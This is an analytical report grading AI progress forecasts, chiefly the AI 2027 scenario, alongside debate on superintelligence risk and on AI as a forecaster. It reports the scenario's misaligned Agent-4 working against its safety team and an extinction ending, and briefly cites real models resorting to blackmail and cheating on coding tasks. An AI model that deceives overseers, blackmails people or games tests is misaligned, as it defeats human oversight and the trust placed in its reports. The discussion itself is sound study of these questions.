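| Mathematics contests | Olympiad gold by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Gold in July 2025 | Much too slow |
| Famous open problems | AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2030: 20% (LEAP experts) | Two solved by November 2026 | Much too slow |
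| Benchmarks, about three years ahead | 7% to 20% (superforecasters), 21% to 44% (experts) for the scores reached | Scores reached | Too slow |
| Benchmarks, one year ahead | Five medians (AI Digest survey) | Four within 13 points or very close, Cybench 20 points higher | Mostly small |
| Biology tests | AI matches the best virologists after 2030 (most experts and forecasters) | Matched by April 2025 | More than five years too slow |
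| AI company revenue | $16 billion at the end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | $30.4 billion | About five months too slow |
| Use at work | 18% of work hours in 2030 (LEAP experts) | On course for about 19% | Small so far |
| Driverless taxis | 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 (LEAP experts) | About 0.5% in November 2026 | About five years too fast, if Waymo's growth continues |
| Everyday organising | Child's birthday party by the end of 2026: 80% (Cotra) | Unclear | Possibly too fast |
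| Public concern | 2% name technology as the top problem at the end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | About 0.6% | Too fast |
| Investment and geopolitics | Eight one-year predictions (State of AI Report) | Two right, two partly right, four wrong | Often the wrong year |
| Climate technology, for comparison | Hydrogen at $4.50 (superforecasters) or $3.50 (experts) a kilogram in 2024 | $7.50 | Too fast |

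## Detailed scenarios and how they were graded

Survey respondents answer separate questions about revenue, benchmarks and public opinion, so they don't have to explain how their answers fit together. A scenario combines these subjects in one specific, dated course of events. The best-known recent example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), describes AI progress from clumsy assistants to superintelligence in December 2027.

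*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) explains how the AI Futures Project also uses its story to forecast. The group writes down a detailed course of events, waits, and checks whether the world is roughly following it. If so, the group estimates how fast the world is moving compared with the story and shifts the later dates to match. The method works only if the story gets the order of events about right. If the world is heading somewhere else, its relative speed has no clear meaning.

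### From clumsy agents to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads the field. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but they often fail. More specialised agents are starting to change how programmers and researchers work. OpenBrain focuses on AI that helps with AI research, and by early 2026 it is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to centralise the country's AI research around one company and sends most new chips to a site at a nuclear power plant. By late 2026 AI has taken some jobs and created others, and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

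In January 2027, a model called Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in February China steals it. In March, Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, able to do any coding that the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Because coding is only part of research, algorithmic progress is just four times as fast as it would be without AI, but by June it is ten times as fast.

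By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and its copies make a year of algorithmic progress every week. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that it is working against them, a whistleblower leaks their memo, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

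*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI wipes out humanity by mid-2030 (as summarised in HotNews.ro, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026). In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. Its authors prefer the second ending but do not recommend either as a plan.

### From a pace to a date

In February 2026 the authors estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

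In the story, OpenBrain has an automated coder by January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, the same events take 28 months (21 ÷ 0.75), so the automated coder arrives in August 2027. The authors round this to mid-2027. The table does the same for later milestones.

| Pace | Automated Coder | Superhuman AI Researcher | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | January 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
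| 90% | March 2027 | November 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | May 2028 | November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | November 2028 | May 2029 |

Stretching every interval by the same factor is crude. In February the authors expected growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow. When they used the AI Futures Model to account for this, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. That two-year takeoff is about twice as long as Kokotajlo's median at the time.

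Kokotajlo gave the method little independent weight. In August he moved his date for the Automated Coder only one month earlier because of it. His median was then November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

### Item by item

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
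| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $55 billion | $68 billion by the third quarter (Anthropic) |
| An AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months (February 2026) |
| Gap between the best American and Chinese models | About 6 months | About 4 months (August 2026) |
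| China starts to merge its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

Revenue has done best. Anthropic passed the story's figure for the end of 2026 with at least three months to spare.

Coding and research uplift looked like one of the worst misses in February, when its pace scored 17%. Replying to an outside assessment by Second Thoughts, one of the authors said the score was so low mostly because they had changed their minds about how much uplift there was in April 2025. They wrote the story before METR published its finding that AI tools slowed experienced developers down.

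An invented example shows how a revised starting point can do this. Suppose the authors first estimated uplift at 1.3x and expected it to rise by 0.3 within a year. They later decide that it started at 1.1x and has risen to 1.35x. Measured from the old starting point, uplift has risen by 0.05, which is 17% of the predicted gain. Measured from the new one, it has risen by 0.25, or 83%. The AI Futures Project says that using the old starting point arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh. The lower grade is fair for the forecast, since the authors did get the level wrong, but it is a poor measure of how fast uplift was growing.

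The authors said their biggest error was on public salience. In the story, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027. The actual share naming computers and advancing technology was about 0.6% at the end of 2025, and the survey had shown no increase by August 2026. The authors think AI has become much more prominent anyway and wonder whether they picked the wrong measure. A reader of their blog replied that the authors mostly hear from people who already care about AI, which seems right. But public awareness has little direct effect on how fast AI improves, so there is a good case for leaving it out when estimating dates, which would make the dates earlier.

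The Chinese government has not merged its AI companies as the scenario predicted, and it may never do so, whereas a slow trend can still reach the predicted level a year late. In the story, fear of China is the main reason OpenBrain and the White House continue despite the warnings about Agent-4. If China stays less centralised, they might decide differently in the autumn of 2027, and adjusting the scenario's pace doesn't account for that.

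Time horizon is the hardest item to grade. In February, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. The typical path reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes in May. If that doubles every four months, it will reach about 12 hours by the end of December, far short of the prediction. If Redwood Research is right that time horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check, the prediction would come true on those tasks.

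Naam argues that the gap is widening in real work. The length of tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than in the scenario. These data reflect what the scenario describes more closely than a benchmark does, but they cover only four months at one company.

### How the average changes the score

The February figure of 65% depends on how the authors weighted their results. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, so weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors instead weighted each category equally, which gives 58% to 66%, because they are more unsure about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself. By the calculation used above, 58% implies that the Automated Coder arrives in April 2028, and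 84% implies May 2027.

The rise between February and August is also hard to interpret because the authors dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 from the list. One of the dropped benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, where scores had risen 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Removing it raises the average without any new progress in AI.

An independent tracker gives each of 53 predictions from the story a status instead of averaging them. In the spring of 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The person who runs it summarises this as 51% confirmed, ahead or on track (27 of 53). The figure rises to 87% (27 of 31) if the predictions that are emerging or not yet testable are left out. Some of the predictions were easy, which makes the high share less impressive.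 For example, the description of how companies train chatbots was, by the authors' own account, already true when the story was published.

According to the tracker, several dangers have come earlier than in the story, even though most capabilities have come later. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own. In the story, Agent-2 has comparable hacking skills in early 2027. A single estimate of how fast events are moving relative to the story can therefore make some risks seem further away than they are.

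### Ahead of the story in November

METR's report on Anthropic changed how the story compares with reality. Lifland and colleagues concluded in November that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI progress as much as the story projected for five months later.

The size of this lead depends on how much of AI progress comes from better algorithms. In the story, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, while the 1.7x speed-up from METR's figures applies to all progress, including gains from more computing power. On the story's assumption that algorithms account for about half of progress, a 1.7x overall speed-up means that algorithms are improving 2.4 times as fast as they would without AI (0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.7). OpenBrain reaches that speed around January 2027, which makes the lead about two months. If algorithms account for only a quarter of progress, they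 must be improving 3.8 times as fast. OpenBrain reaches that speed in March, which makes the lead about four months.

Uplift went from one of the worst items in February to ahead of schedule in November. Some of that change is real, but much of it reflects how little anyone knew about uplift. According to Mother Jones, one sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that METR's heavily redacted report "is missing too much", and Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

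The authors' own forecasts have changed much more than the dates given by a simple calculation from the scenario's pace. In January 2026, HotNews.ro reported that they had delayed their forecast for superintelligence to 2034. In November they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. Over the same year, the calculated date for the Automated Coder moved only from December 2027 to August 2027. Zvi argues in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that people should have made a large part of this change months earlier, because AI companies had already said how fast they were moving. Zvi still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. None of these dates has arrived, so the calculation's steadiness is not yet evidence that it is accurate.

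### Two older forecasts

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes largely from "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly predicted that models would reason step by step in writing and that developers would get better answers by letting them compute for longer. He also foresaw training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips. His worst miss was probably his prediction that AI would make propaganda much more powerful. An *AI 2027* co-author has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared.

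The 2021 scenario has no score comparable to the 65%. *AI 2027* calls it surprisingly successful overall, though it got many things wrong. The scenario is good evidence that Kokotajlo can foresee trends in AI, but some caution is needed because people remember the one scenario from 2021 that did well and not the others.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay from June 2024, is more an argument than a story, but it includes predictions with dates. Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, expected AI that could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, spending on a trillion-dollar scale, and an American government project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. A scorecard from mid-2026 rated three of eight predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The clearest success was his prediction about investment, which had grown even faster than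 he expected.

The only prediction graded as a failure in the scorecard was that freely available models would fade as companies kept their best methods secret. Chinese models that anyone can download were only three to six months behind the leaders. Much of Aschenbrenner's advice was to tighten security at the laboratories, which achieves less if rivals can catch up within months anyway. One critic of the grade replied that these models were still too far behind the best ones to make an arms race less urgent. The scorecard's author conceded that the prediction holds if it meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary.

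An evaluation from March 2026 had instead called revenue the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate at the time was $60 billion. The industry has since reached $100 billion, a few months late at most, with Anthropic and OpenAI together selling at a rate of $108 billion a year in the third quarter. No company that sells mainly AI had reached $100 billion alone, so the prediction is still a miss if it meant one such company. The March evaluation, for which Claude did most of the analysis, was wrong to mark the prediction as missed three months before its deadline, when revenue was growing several-fold a year.

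### Objections and replies

Every detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario has ten turning points, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepts this but thinks that working through one course of events is still valuable. Lifland and his coauthors compare it to the way military planners work through a war over Taiwan. Writing out a full scenario also exposes gaps that a general argument can hide, and it lets critics say exactly where they disagree.

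This is a good answer for planning. It also works for grading, because the authors score revenue, benchmarks and time horizons separately, so the whole story doesn't have to come true. The danger is that readers find a vivid story more believable than a vague one, when they should find it less believable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction, but that doesn't explain why its revenue forecasts were so close.

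The story was also faster than its authors expected. Kokotajlo and Lifland said in the first footnote that it showed roughly their most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were later. Co-author Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as faster than about 80% of possible futures, and gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped with the timelines, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. Readers were more likely to remember the "2027" in the title than the footnote, and in November 2025 the authors added a clarification near the top of the page.

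In the story, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 allows about 39 months, which is 69% of the story's pace. The February grade of 65% was therefore close to what he had expected all along, and the August grade was at or above it. By the same calculation, Lifland's 2030 median implies a pace of about 37%. People who took the slow start as a failure were comparing reality with the story instead of with these forecasts. The grades and medians are only roughly comparable, because a forecaster can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think AGI is a long way beyond them.

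Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, objects that the real world has enormous inertia, which will delay complete social change. The evidence on adoption supports him, but most of the story's important events happen inside one company, which needs only its own staff to use its AI. Inertia is a stronger objection if it also slows work inside AI companies, as Naam's data suggest. The story's authors consider the part up to 2026 much better grounded, because they mostly extended existing trends. From 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up research, and they thought this could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower. Good grades for 2025 and 2026 therefore only weakly support the predictions for later years.

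The authors grade themselves. They chose the predictions, the weights and which predictions stayed on the list until August, and they estimated uplift largely by judgement. But they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative result, publicly corrected the faulty time-horizon curve, and in February chose the average that made their forecast look worse. Outside checks have given similar results. In March a reader of their blog posted an estimate by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro that the pace was 70%, though the model may have found the authors' figure. A better safeguard would be to fix the measures and weights for 2027 before the year begins and have someone else do the scoring.

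## Why some effects can be foreseen and others cannot

In 2025 the same forecasters came close on most AI benchmarks and greatly overestimated public concern about AI, so how well people can forecast depends partly on the question. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares divide questions about the future into easy calls and hard calls. People can make an easy call confidently without working out the details, but the answer to a hard call depends on them. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two examples of easy calls from the book. Nobody knows which lottery numbers will come up, but a person who buys one ticket will almost certainly not win. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt.

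### Why dates are hard

It is usually hard to predict when a new technology will arrive. On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Leo Szilard, the first physicist to predict nuclear chain reactions. In 1939 Szilard wrote a letter to warn the United States about nuclear weapons, but he could not have predicted that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares are likewise sure that people can build superintelligence, but they do not claim to know when.

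A simple model shows how we can be confident that a technology will arrive without knowing when. Suppose it has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it does. The chance that it arrives within a century is then over 99%, but the 80% interval for the date runs from two years to 45. This assumes that the yearly chance never drops to zero. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement that would reduce it to zero, so even for them the easy call depends on people continuing to build more capable AI.

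Their evidence that it is hard to predict when general AI will arrive includes forecasts from the site Metaculus. In 2021 its forecasters expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. In 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033. Over those two years, the expected wait fell from 28 years to ten. ChatGPT came out during that time, so the forecasters had good reason to change their minds, and nobody knows yet whether 2033 is more accurate than 2049. But anyone who had planned around the 2021 forecast would soon have had to revise their plans.

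Older forecasts were no more reliable. *How We're Predicting AI* examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts' dates were inconsistent with one another and indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to predict that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they were writing.

The judgement that something is an easy call can itself be wrong. The easy calls Quirk found in the book include human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. They also include the prediction that Vesna Vulović would die in a 1972 plane crash, which the book cites because she survived. Quirk accepts that artificial minds will greatly exceed human ones and could defeat humanity, but is less sure that they would choose to. People expect lottery tickets to lose and ice to melt because they have seen both happen many times.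 Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so confidence about what it would do has to come from an argument.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Part of that argument comes from chess. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better player than some ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict how their moves would differ, so he would make the same guess for either of them in any position. But his belief still lets him predict that Kasparov will win the game. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city cannot predict each turn a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can predict that they will get there.

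*Vingean uncertainty*, an article named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, makes the argument more precise. Suppose a spectator watches the chess computer Deep Blue and assigns a probability to each of its possible moves. Now replace Deep Blue with a player that picks its moves at random, using exactly those probabilities. The spectator's forecast for each move is the same, but they expect Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a good one that the spectator missed, while a surprising move by the random player is probably a blunder. So the spectator can know something about the result that their probabilities for the moves don't include.

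Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to AI in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, also on the book's website. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict its actions, but the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

The chess argument works only if the forecaster knows what the player wants and that the player is good enough to get it. In chess both are clear. The rules are fixed, the game has a defined end, and Kasparov wants to win. Society has no final position, and its billions of players can form alliances, change sides or alter the rules. The AI's goal is also unknown, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think nobody can predict which preferences an AI will end up with. The chess argument therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence would get what it wants, but doesn't show what it would want. To predict extinction,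 Yudkowsky and Soares also need to claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to use up the resources people need to live.

Even the claim that a more intelligent system would get its way depends on the starting position. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes an amateur's games against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, with some of the program's pieces removed. The amateur concluded that intelligence does not obviously beat a large advantage in resources. Readers objected that Stockfish plays as if its opponent were equally strong, so, unlike human players, it does not set traps for weak opponents. One reader pointed to the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who gave up his queen in every game of an online series and still reached a rating of 2500, the level of many chess masters. Others thought chess was too unlike the real world for either result to matter much.

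How much extra intelligence helps also depends on the situation. Anyone can learn to draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, however clever. Intelligence can help far more in the real world, but parts of it, like the weather, are chaotic, so tiny gaps in knowledge ruin long-range predictions however good the reasoning. Chaos does not always protect against a clever opponent, though, because a chaotic system can sometimes still be controlled. A reader of Understanding AI pointed out that the hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, yet fast and fairly simple control systems keep it in place.

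The chess argument helps little with forecasting the years before superintelligence. AI is not yet reliably better than people at achieving goals in the world, and its effects depend on what millions of people with conflicting aims do with it. A weaker version of the argument applies to companies, because their goal is mostly known. Christiano predicts from incentives that somebody will build a profitable cruder system before the finished one, but he doesn't predict who will do it or how.

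### Can anyone check a theory of the end?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know how the story ends but not what happens in the middle, which makes it hard to tell whether they are right before it is too late. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu work at the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They mainly dispute the theory that AIs trained with current methods will have alien motives, rather than any claim about dates. They argue that nobody can test this theory if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such models behave in a friendly way.

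Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from existing systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human failings, and so fit a theory of human-like motives better than one of alien motives. Both sides can explain the same behaviour after the event, which suggests that neither made a precise enough prediction beforehand.

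Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reply. Whether evidence can test a theory depends on what the rival theory predicts. The prediction that general AI was coming was risky when the rival view was that it was a fantasy, and it has done well. But a rival who also expects powerful AI, and thinks it will be friendly, may agree with them about almost everything until the end, which makes the friendly theory just as hard to check. If both views gave the same probability to everything that has happened so far, a reader who began with odds of one to four between them should still hold those odds.

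This answers the charge that the theory is unscientific, but it does not justify great confidence in it. Most good theories of an outcome predict at least something that happens before it. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth cannot predict its colour, but can say where it should appear next month. Yudkowsky's predictions of this kind have had mixed results. He thought AI was more likely to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 than Christiano did, and it won. But *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes a passage in which he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

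### Are earlier changes easier to predict?

Forethought takes an apparently opposite view, that people can predict the earlier changes from AI better than the later ones, and can better tell how to influence them. Much of the evidence on forecasting supports this. In 2015 the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But superforecasters' accuracy also falls as they look further ahead. Predictions of AI benchmarks were much better one year ahead than three.

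The two claims are partly about different things. Forethought compares early changes with late ones, described in similar detail, while Yudkowsky and Soares compare a broad outcome with the detailed steps that lead to it. Both patterns appear in weather forecasting, where the weather in ten days is easier to predict than the weather in twenty, but harder to predict than whether July will be warmer than January.

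Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Forethought about whether the path to superintelligence changes the outcome. Suppose there are two equally likely paths, and people stay in control with a probability of 10% on one and 12% on the other. A forecaster who cannot tell which path the world is on can say 11% and be nearly right either way. If the probabilities are 10% and 90%, the forecast becomes 50%, and a planner can learn very little from it without knowing the path. Yudkowsky and Soares think the world resembles the first case. Forethought advises using early changes to prepare people for later ones, which makes sense only if the world is closer to the second.

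Forethought adds that people may be able to choose the order of changes. For example, funders and developers could speed up AI that helps people coordinate, so that it arrives before an intelligence explosion. If that works, people could predict part of the order because they planned it. The essay's claim about predictability is weaker than it sounds, because the early changes include elections, layoffs and new habits, which are hard to predict even a year ahead.

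### Five things that help

Judging by what has happened so far, a long series of measurements is perhaps the most useful thing a forecaster can have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the statistician Nate Silver said AI would match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. The institute was already scoring AI models and people on the same questions. Its work suggested that AI would overtake people in late 2026, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* noted, and in July 2026 the institute found that AI had probably caught up. The LEAP experts who underestimated AI's progress on the Millennium Prize Problems had no such series, because AI had not yet solved any of the problems when they made their forecasts.

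An effect is also easier to foresee if it is the sum of many small decisions. The ice cube is easy to predict for the same reason. Suppose each of 1,000 firms has a 30% chance of adopting some tool. If they decide independently, the share that adopts it will be between about 27% and 33% 95% of the time. A government with a 30% chance of adopting a policy makes only one decision, so the outcome is much less certain. Millions of workers and managers determine the share of work hours in which Americans use AI, and that share is so far on course to match LEAP's forecast. The merger of China's AI projects in *AI 2027* depended on a few officials, and there was no sign of it by August 2026. But large numbers help much less if everyone reacts to the same news. If the correlation between any two firms' decisions is just 0.1, the standard deviation of the share rises from 1.4 percentage points to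 about 15.

Forecasts get worse as the chain from capability to effect gets longer. A benchmark score measures capability directly, whereas a driverless taxi ride also needs a car, a permit, an investor and a willing passenger. If a forecaster is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 at each of four steps, and the errors are independent, the typical error at the end is a factor of about 2.25 (1.5 to the power of √4). LEAP's forecast for driverless taxis already looks far too high, even though the cars have had a good safety record.

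A forecast also needs a category that still exists when the forecast is checked. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerous its models were at persuasion, but OpenAI then stopped rating persuasion. As a result, nobody can use that question to find out who was right about whether AI would become dangerously persuasive. Forecasts of employment by occupation could have the same problem if "programmer" comes to mean somebody who supervises AI.

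Finally, people may react to the forecast. Early in 2026 Citrini Research published a fictional report, dated June 2028, in which AI has pushed unemployment to 10.2% and the American stock market has fallen 38%. Software and payments companies then lost more than $200 billion in market value in a single day, according to Westenberg's *Everything is (going to be) awesome*. This is one blogger's account, and shares fall for many reasons, but traders can act on a prediction within minutes. Other forecasts come true because the forecaster brings them about. Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms* points out that you can easily predict where someone will be tomorrow if you put them in jail. OpenAI's prediction that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026 was partly of this kind, since it was also the company's plan.

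A warning can make the disaster it predicts less likely. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance if nobody expects it, and every ten points of probability in a respected forecast prompt enough precautions to cut the real chance by five points. If the forecaster announces 60%, the chance falls to 30%, so the forecast is wrong. Only a forecast of 40% stays correct after people have read it, because it cuts the chance by 20 points, from 60% to 40%. Quirk similarly argues that those who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within decades were right about the danger but underestimated people's ability to avoid it.

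These five features fit the results partly because the results suggested them, so they still need testing on forecasts that have not resolved. AI companies' revenue already fits the pattern poorly. It had a measured trend, many customers and a fairly short chain, yet the AI Digest's respondents expected only about half of what the companies earned.

### Effects of effects, and the Collingridge dilemma

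Second-order effects, the effects of effects, are harder to foresee than the changes that cause them. Many people predicted that AI would write a lot of code, but fewer predicted that the extra code would pile up at review, as it did in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. Similarly, a forecaster could work out from the growth in computing power that companies would build many more data centres, but would have found it harder to predict that opposition to those centres would help decide American primaries.

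Some effects are hard to foresee partly because changes interact. Ten changes can combine in 45 pairs, and 20 changes in 190. An effect can also push in the opposite direction from its cause, as when faster coding makes reviews slower. Suppose a forecaster has an 80% chance of getting the direction right at each step in a chain of effects, and that two mistakes cancel out. The chance of having the right direction is then 68% after two steps and 56% after four, which is little better than guessing.

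Anyone who wants to regulate a technology early faces the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

AI may make the dilemma worse by shortening the time between the two stages. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could speed up research enough to bring a century of technological progress in a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions coming in rapid succession. If that progress took five years, society would have six months to notice and fix a problem it would once have had a decade to address. Legislatures and courts would not speed up as much unless AI helped them too. Some decisions leave no time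 for correction, such as letting people download a model, because the company cannot take the copies back.

The usual response to the dilemma is to correct mistakes as they appear, which requires less foresight. Barnett and colleagues argue that this is how cars, planes and electricity became safe, and that OpenAI made its language models much more controllable by releasing them, watching what went wrong and fixing it. They expect a long period when AI is powerful enough to cause trouble but not to take over, and they expect people to learn from the trouble. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers can test their ideas only on AI that is too weak to defeat humanity, and that those ideas must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough. Trial and error seems a good way to handle most early effects, such as bad advice from chatbots or job losses in one industry, but it is a poor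 way to handle changes that nobody can reverse. There will be more of these irreversible changes the faster AI improves.

### Do forecasters know where they will be wrong?

Forecasters can identify their least reliable forecasts and give those wider ranges or less extreme probabilities. They cannot know in which direction a forecast will be wrong, because if they did, they would already have changed it.

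Sorting questions by how predictable they are helps even a forecaster who is already well calibrated, meaning that things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. If they gave 100 questions an 80% chance each, but could sort them into 50 that deserve 95% and 50 that deserve 65%, their expected Brier score would improve from 0.16 to about 0.14. According to an interview from the Future of Life Institute, it is easy to be calibrated by giving everything a 50% chance, and much harder to be both calibrated and precise.

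The record suggests that forecasters have only a rough idea of where they are weak. In the AI Digest survey, respondents' ranges were about wide enough on benchmarks but far too narrow on revenue, so most did not realise that they should be less certain about revenue. The superforecasters who almost ruled out Olympiad gold by 2025 were even less aware that they might be wrong. LEAP's experts did better in one respect, because their answers about the Millennium Prize Problems in 2040 differed so widely that a reader could see how little anyone knew.

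Even Cotra, whose odds for 2026 look about right on average, gave AI an 80% chance both of solving the hardest Olympiad problem and of organizing a child's birthday party, which it may not manage. Forecasters could test themselves more directly by writing down beforehand which answers they trust least, then checking whether those had the largest errors.

### AI as a forecaster

AI systems may soon answer such questions better than people. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times reports that AIs also came second and fifth. The contest's questions covered events over a few months, such as whether an American state or a European Union country would restrict the building of data centres.

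Metaculus also compares AI systems with its professional forecasters. Its spring round matched a team of ten professionals against the ten best AI entrants on 99 questions that resolved between January and May, including how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The next round, with questions from May to August, ended in a statistical tie, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in the spring, down from 20 points a year earlier.

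In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. AI tied with them almost a year before then, but the projection was for standard models given the same simple prompt, and the best tournament entrants are specialised systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May the standard models were still approaching the average of Metaculus's ordinary users.

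Other tests put AI roughly level with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the lead of a system called Cassi AI over superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, a lead at least that large would appear by chance 41% of the time, so the result doesn't show that either is more accurate. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had objected in April 2026 that claims of parity relied on questions about long data series with quick feedback, where AI has its largest advantage. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but it is right that such questions are the easiest for a machine.

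Superforecasters' advantage is also smaller than their name suggests. *The copier line* calculates that, of 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price they had been shown and none demonstrably did better. The benchmark therefore shows no clear example of what *Vingean uncertainty* would have us look for, an AI that wins in ways we cannot follow. The best forecasters may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict about world events, a possibility that Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses.

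AI's main advantage in forecasting is the amount of work it can do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, says that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The article also says that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much and miss connections that people would make, and it describes tournament wins as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

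None of these contests tests the forecasts that matter most for the years before superintelligence. Many of these are conditional, such as what will happen if no government slows AI down. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts there think AI is still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expect it to improve gradually.

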